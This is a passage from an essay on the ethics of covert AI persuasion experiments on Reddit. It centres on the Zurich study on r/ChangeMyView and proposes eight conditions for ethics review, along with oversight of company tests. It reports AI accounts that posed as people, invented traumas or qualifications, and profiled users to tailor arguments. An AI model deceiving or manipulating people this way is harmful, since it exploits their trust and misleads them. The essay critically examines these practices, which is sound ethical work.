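The line between silence and lying is not always clear. Krafft and colleagues point out that even a bot that upvotes random posts misleads people, because an upvote implies a preference the bot doesn't have. By that standard, a randomly chosen message that says "I like your emotional tone and empathy" is an outright falsehood. Silence can also mislead, depending on what users expect. If an account doesn't disclose that it is an AI, that implies little on a forum full of bots, but users of r/ChangeMyView, which bans undisclosed AI comments, could reasonably assume that every account is a person.

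A total ban on false identities would also rule out the study of job applications, which depended on invented applicants. Krafft and colleagues class that study as deception by omission, but a CV for an invented person is full of false statements. The study seems acceptable mainly because each employer lost only a few minutes and because it exposed a wrong done to other people. But a forum user who believes she is talking to another survivor may reveal something she has told nobody else, and someone who trusts a supposed counsellor may act on the advice. So what people are likely to do because they believe a statement matters more than whether the statement is false.

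### What counts as minimal risk

The University of Zurich considered the risks of the Reddit study minimal, but Fiesler disagreed. Both applied the idea that research without consent should be no more dangerous than daily life, which leaves open whose daily life should be the comparison.

Krafft and colleagues take it to mean that researchers should use bots only in communities that already have them, and that the bots should do nothing unusual there. They admit that a stricter rule would also require people to know about the bots. The award experiment comes close to meeting the basic rule, since bots are common on Reddit and users do give each other awards. But every award came with a direct message, and Krafft and colleagues advise against sending those to random strangers. The Zurich experiment fails more clearly because r/ChangeMyView banned undisclosed bots. Some may already have been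 posting there, but the community had not accepted them as part of ordinary life.

Committees should also consider the people who would be hurt most, not only the typical reader. If one in 500 of the Zurich team's 1,783 comments had caused serious distress, three or four people would have been harmed even though nearly everyone else was fine. The filters that Oda and colleagues used address this better than a general judgement that the average risk is low, because they keep researchers away from the people most likely to be vulnerable. Filters make mistakes, however, and Oda and colleagues had to remove several problem cases that the filters had missed.

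### What review should require

A committee that allows some covert experiments needs conditions that would have stopped the worst parts of the Zurich study without stopping useful research. The eight conditions below come from critics' proposals and from the failures of that study, and each has a drawback.

Researchers should have to show that a covert experiment is necessary by explaining which less intrusive designs they considered and what each could not test. Ideally, they would start with offline tests, move on to volunteers, and experiment covertly only on questions those methods left unanswered. This requirement would have exposed a weakness in the Zurich plan, since the team could have tested personalised arguments on people who had agreed to take part. However, it is hard to prove that no other method would work, and a committee without experts in the field may accept a weak claim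 made confidently or reject a sound one. An outside reviewer who knows the methods would help.

**Community agreement.** Researchers should get written permission from a forum's moderators before they intervene. Moderators have the best idea of what their users expect and which subjects are sensitive, and asking them takes little effort. But some communities will refuse because they have something to hide. Krafft and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher used Twitter accounts to reprimand people for using racial slurs, and those people were unlikely to volunteer. A committee could make an exception when a group is harming others and the experiment addresses that harm, but it should not do so merely because a refusal is inconvenient.

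A review committee should forbid AI accounts from inventing traumas, illnesses or qualifications when they talk to people who have not consented. Such claims exploit sympathy and trust, and the Coalition for Independent Technology Research adds that they misrepresent the groups the AI impersonates. Real propagandists do invent victims, so a ban makes covert experiments less realistic. Researchers can still run realistic tests with volunteers and tell them the truth as soon as the conversation ends.

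**Researchers should not profile people without their consent.** People who post about football and taxes have not agreed to let a model work out their ethnicity or politics. A malicious operator would do this, and researchers need to know whether it works, but they can ask volunteers to donate the information, much as Velez and colleagues invited participants to import their preferences from other chatbots.

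An ethics committee's judgement applies only to the design it has seen, so a changed design may need a new review. The Zurich team reportedly switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to its committee. But repeated review can be too slow for online research. Velez and colleagues added a news story to their platform less than three weeks before the treatment ended, so a committee that took a month to reply would have answered after it was over. A committee could approve some changes in advance, such as new wording or a different pace, but it should always review changes to what the AI may claim, what data it uses or whom it contacts.

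**Stopping rules.** Researchers should state beforehand what would make them pause, such as signs of serious distress or the platform acting against their accounts. Reddit hid most of the Zurich team's accounts early on, so such a rule would have halted the experiment months before it ended. It would also have applied to Oda and colleagues, who continued after Reddit hid two of their human-looking accounts. They later decided not to collect more data because the awards did not seem to benefit anyone.

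A study that stops too early may have deceived people without answering its question. Researchers who stop when the results look good will also tend to overestimate the effect. The rules for stopping a study should therefore be based on harm rather than promising results, and someone outside the team should apply them. That person would have to actively look for harm, because people who don't know they are in a study won't report it.

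**Effective debriefing.** Researchers should tell each person what happened, correct anything false or one-sided, and let them withdraw their data, which Hurst also considers essential. Oda and colleagues plan to post a public explanation on Reddit when their study appears in print. They argue that private messages would not work because users see so much material that they are unlikely to remember an award. That may be true of most recipients, but the researchers could at least contact the many who wrote back to thank them, since they kept those private messages.

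A debriefing can also upset someone who would otherwise never have known about the experiment. In an experiment as mild as the awards, a short private message is probably enough. When an AI has tried to change people's beliefs, its false or one-sided claims may still influence them, and the risk of upsetting them is a poor reason not to correct those claims. Researchers should not run that kind of experiment unless they can reach the people they deceive afterward.

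A committee should be able to refuse an experiment, not just advise against it. The University of Zurich told 404 Media that its committee could only advise. A cautious committee could use the power to refuse to block valuable work, such as the study of job applications, so it should have to give written reasons, and researchers should be able to appeal.

A committee's refusal would still not stop someone who had left the university, but funders and journals can help by requiring evidence that a committee approved the experiment as it was conducted. This would give the moderators the deterrent they wanted without requiring anyone to decide afterwards whether to suppress important results.

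Meeting these conditions would not make every covert experiment acceptable, and a committee could reasonably decide that AI persuasion on a real forum is never acceptable. The conditions would have ruled out the Zurich study, which failed several of them. The award experiment could probably have met them with moderators' permission, honest reasons for the awards and private messages afterwards. The eight-week study met most of them and mainly lacked a debriefing.

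### Whether companies should face the same review

If a university needed permission to steer Maria's opinion on rent caps, it would be odd for the company behind her chatbot not to need it. She would face the same influence, and the company could reach far more people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research thinks companies are probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI than scientists are, with even less oversight. It gives no count, and the secrecy it complains of would make the experiments hard to count.

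Applying university rules to every company test would be a mistake, however. Companies constantly compare versions of their products, and most of these tests, such as one of a new button, don't need an ethics committee. Meyer also identifies a perverse incentive. A company that needs approval to try a change on half its users, but not to impose it on all of them, has a reason to skip the test. People would then be no safer, and nobody would learn what the change did.

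Review would be better based on what a company does to people than on whether it calls this research. A hidden instruction that favours one side of a public issue should need independent review whether it reaches 1% of users or all of them, and so should a test meant to change people's emotions or health decisions. Companies could still test ordinary features freely.

This would be difficult to enforce, because a regulator would have to know about the instruction, and a company could describe political steering as trying to be helpful. A duty to disclose experiments would make evasion harder. The Coalition's statement in the AI Incident Database asks regulators and companies to support such transparency, and suggests that provisions like those in Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act could help. Companies will object that publishing a test in advance reveals their plans to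 competitors and may change how users behave. To protect the result, they could file the details confidentially with a regulator before the test starts and publish them when it ends.
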